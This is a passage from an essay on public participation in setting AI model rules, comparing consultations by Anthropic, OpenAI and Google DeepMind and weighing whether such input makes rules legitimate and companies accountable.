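- **Single AI.** One AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four simulated interviews as well.

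Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 on average, with the agents at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents made up 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction:

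| Measure | Agents' advantage over single AI | Direct discussion's advantage over single AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The advantages are in standard deviations, and the percentages are calculated from these rounded figures. The fairness result is the strongest because participants did not rate direct discussion as significantly fairer than the agents.

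People generally said their agent represented them accurately, so poor representation doesn't seem to explain why they preferred to speak for themselves. They may have valued the discussion itself. Their own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent did. One person felt their agent was "steamrolled", and another found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion. The study didn't include a discussion among people, but participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with one.

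No company policy depended on any of these budgets. The study shows that many Americans on a survey website find the process fair, but it doesn't test whether the process leads to better rules or whether having their agent argue against a rule they disliked would lead people to accept it.

### Whether public input makes the rules legitimate

| Question | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2026) |
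|---|---|---|---|
| What did people see? | Short principles, including other participants' | Chosen prompts, four responses to each, and criteria | Budget questions and an AI discussion |
| Who turned answers into rules? | Researchers, using votes and a cutoff | Researchers and a reasoning model | AI agents |
| Who could refuse? | CIP removed statements; Anthropic decided what to use | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Nobody had to, since no real policy was at stake |
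| Did a deployed model change? | Claude 3's constitution gained one principle | OpenAI revised the Spec, which guides its training | No |

Somebody has to decide how an assistant behaves by default. When CIP announced its work with Anthropic, it argued that public input is crucial if AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. People will never agree on every rule, but they may accept one they dislike if it comes from a fair process. Huang and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, and point out that every participant in their project could propose statements and vote. Rules that a thousand people influenced this way have a better claim to acceptance than rules that a company's staff wrote alone.

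Even if this argument is right, it shows only an improvement. Abiri objects that a company can publish its rules, and even explain them well, without becoming accountable to the people those rules affect. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, which places Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses and users. Public input doesn't make a company accountable if the company decides whether to ask for it, what to ask and what to do with the answers. The company can adopt the suggestions it already liked and cite the consultation as support.

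The record partly supports this objection. Anthropic showed in 2023 that it could train a model on the public's principles, but three years later it wrote a new constitution without a vote. OpenAI selected the prompts for its study, and says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, many of which users can already change, and the least over fixed limits, which users can't change. But OpenAI also published its data and acknowledged many of the study's weaknesses, which a company seeking only an endorsement might not have done.

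The companies' best argument for rejecting some popular proposals is that participants can't see all the risks. OpenAI's participants judged conversations one at a time. They could say whether a sexual story was acceptable for the adult who asked for it, but not whether the model could reliably keep such stories from children or whether users might become emotionally dependent on it. The company has evidence about these risks and has to answer for the harm, so adopting every popular proposal regardless would be irresponsible.

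This is a good reason to let a company refuse particular proposals, but not to let it control which questions people get to answer. A company may also have other reasons for refusing. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, also weighed product changes already under way. When the reason is a hidden risk, the company can often describe the risk in general terms and ask participants again. Some would probably change their minds, and the company would learn how much risk the others are willing to accept.

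Anthis and colleagues suggest that when the company can't share the details, an agent could study the confidential information and argue for the interests of the person it represents without revealing what it learned. But the person couldn't check whether the agent had argued well, and would have to trust an agent that the company might have built. An independent organization would need to run the agents or inspect the discussions. The experiment included no confidential information, so it did not test this proposal.

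Abiri wants public institutions to have the final authority, though he leaves open what form they should take. This would address accountability, but it raises the question of which public should decide. People in India would have no more say in a vote by Americans than in a decision by a company in San Francisco. Public institutions can also loosen rules that many people support. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting, but thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions instead of one chief executive.

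Companies could make their consultations more credible without waiting for new institutions. Before a consultation begins, a company could commit to adopting any proposal that reaches a stated level of support, unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing. Participants could then vote on the final wording, and outsiders could compare the company's reasons with what it later does.
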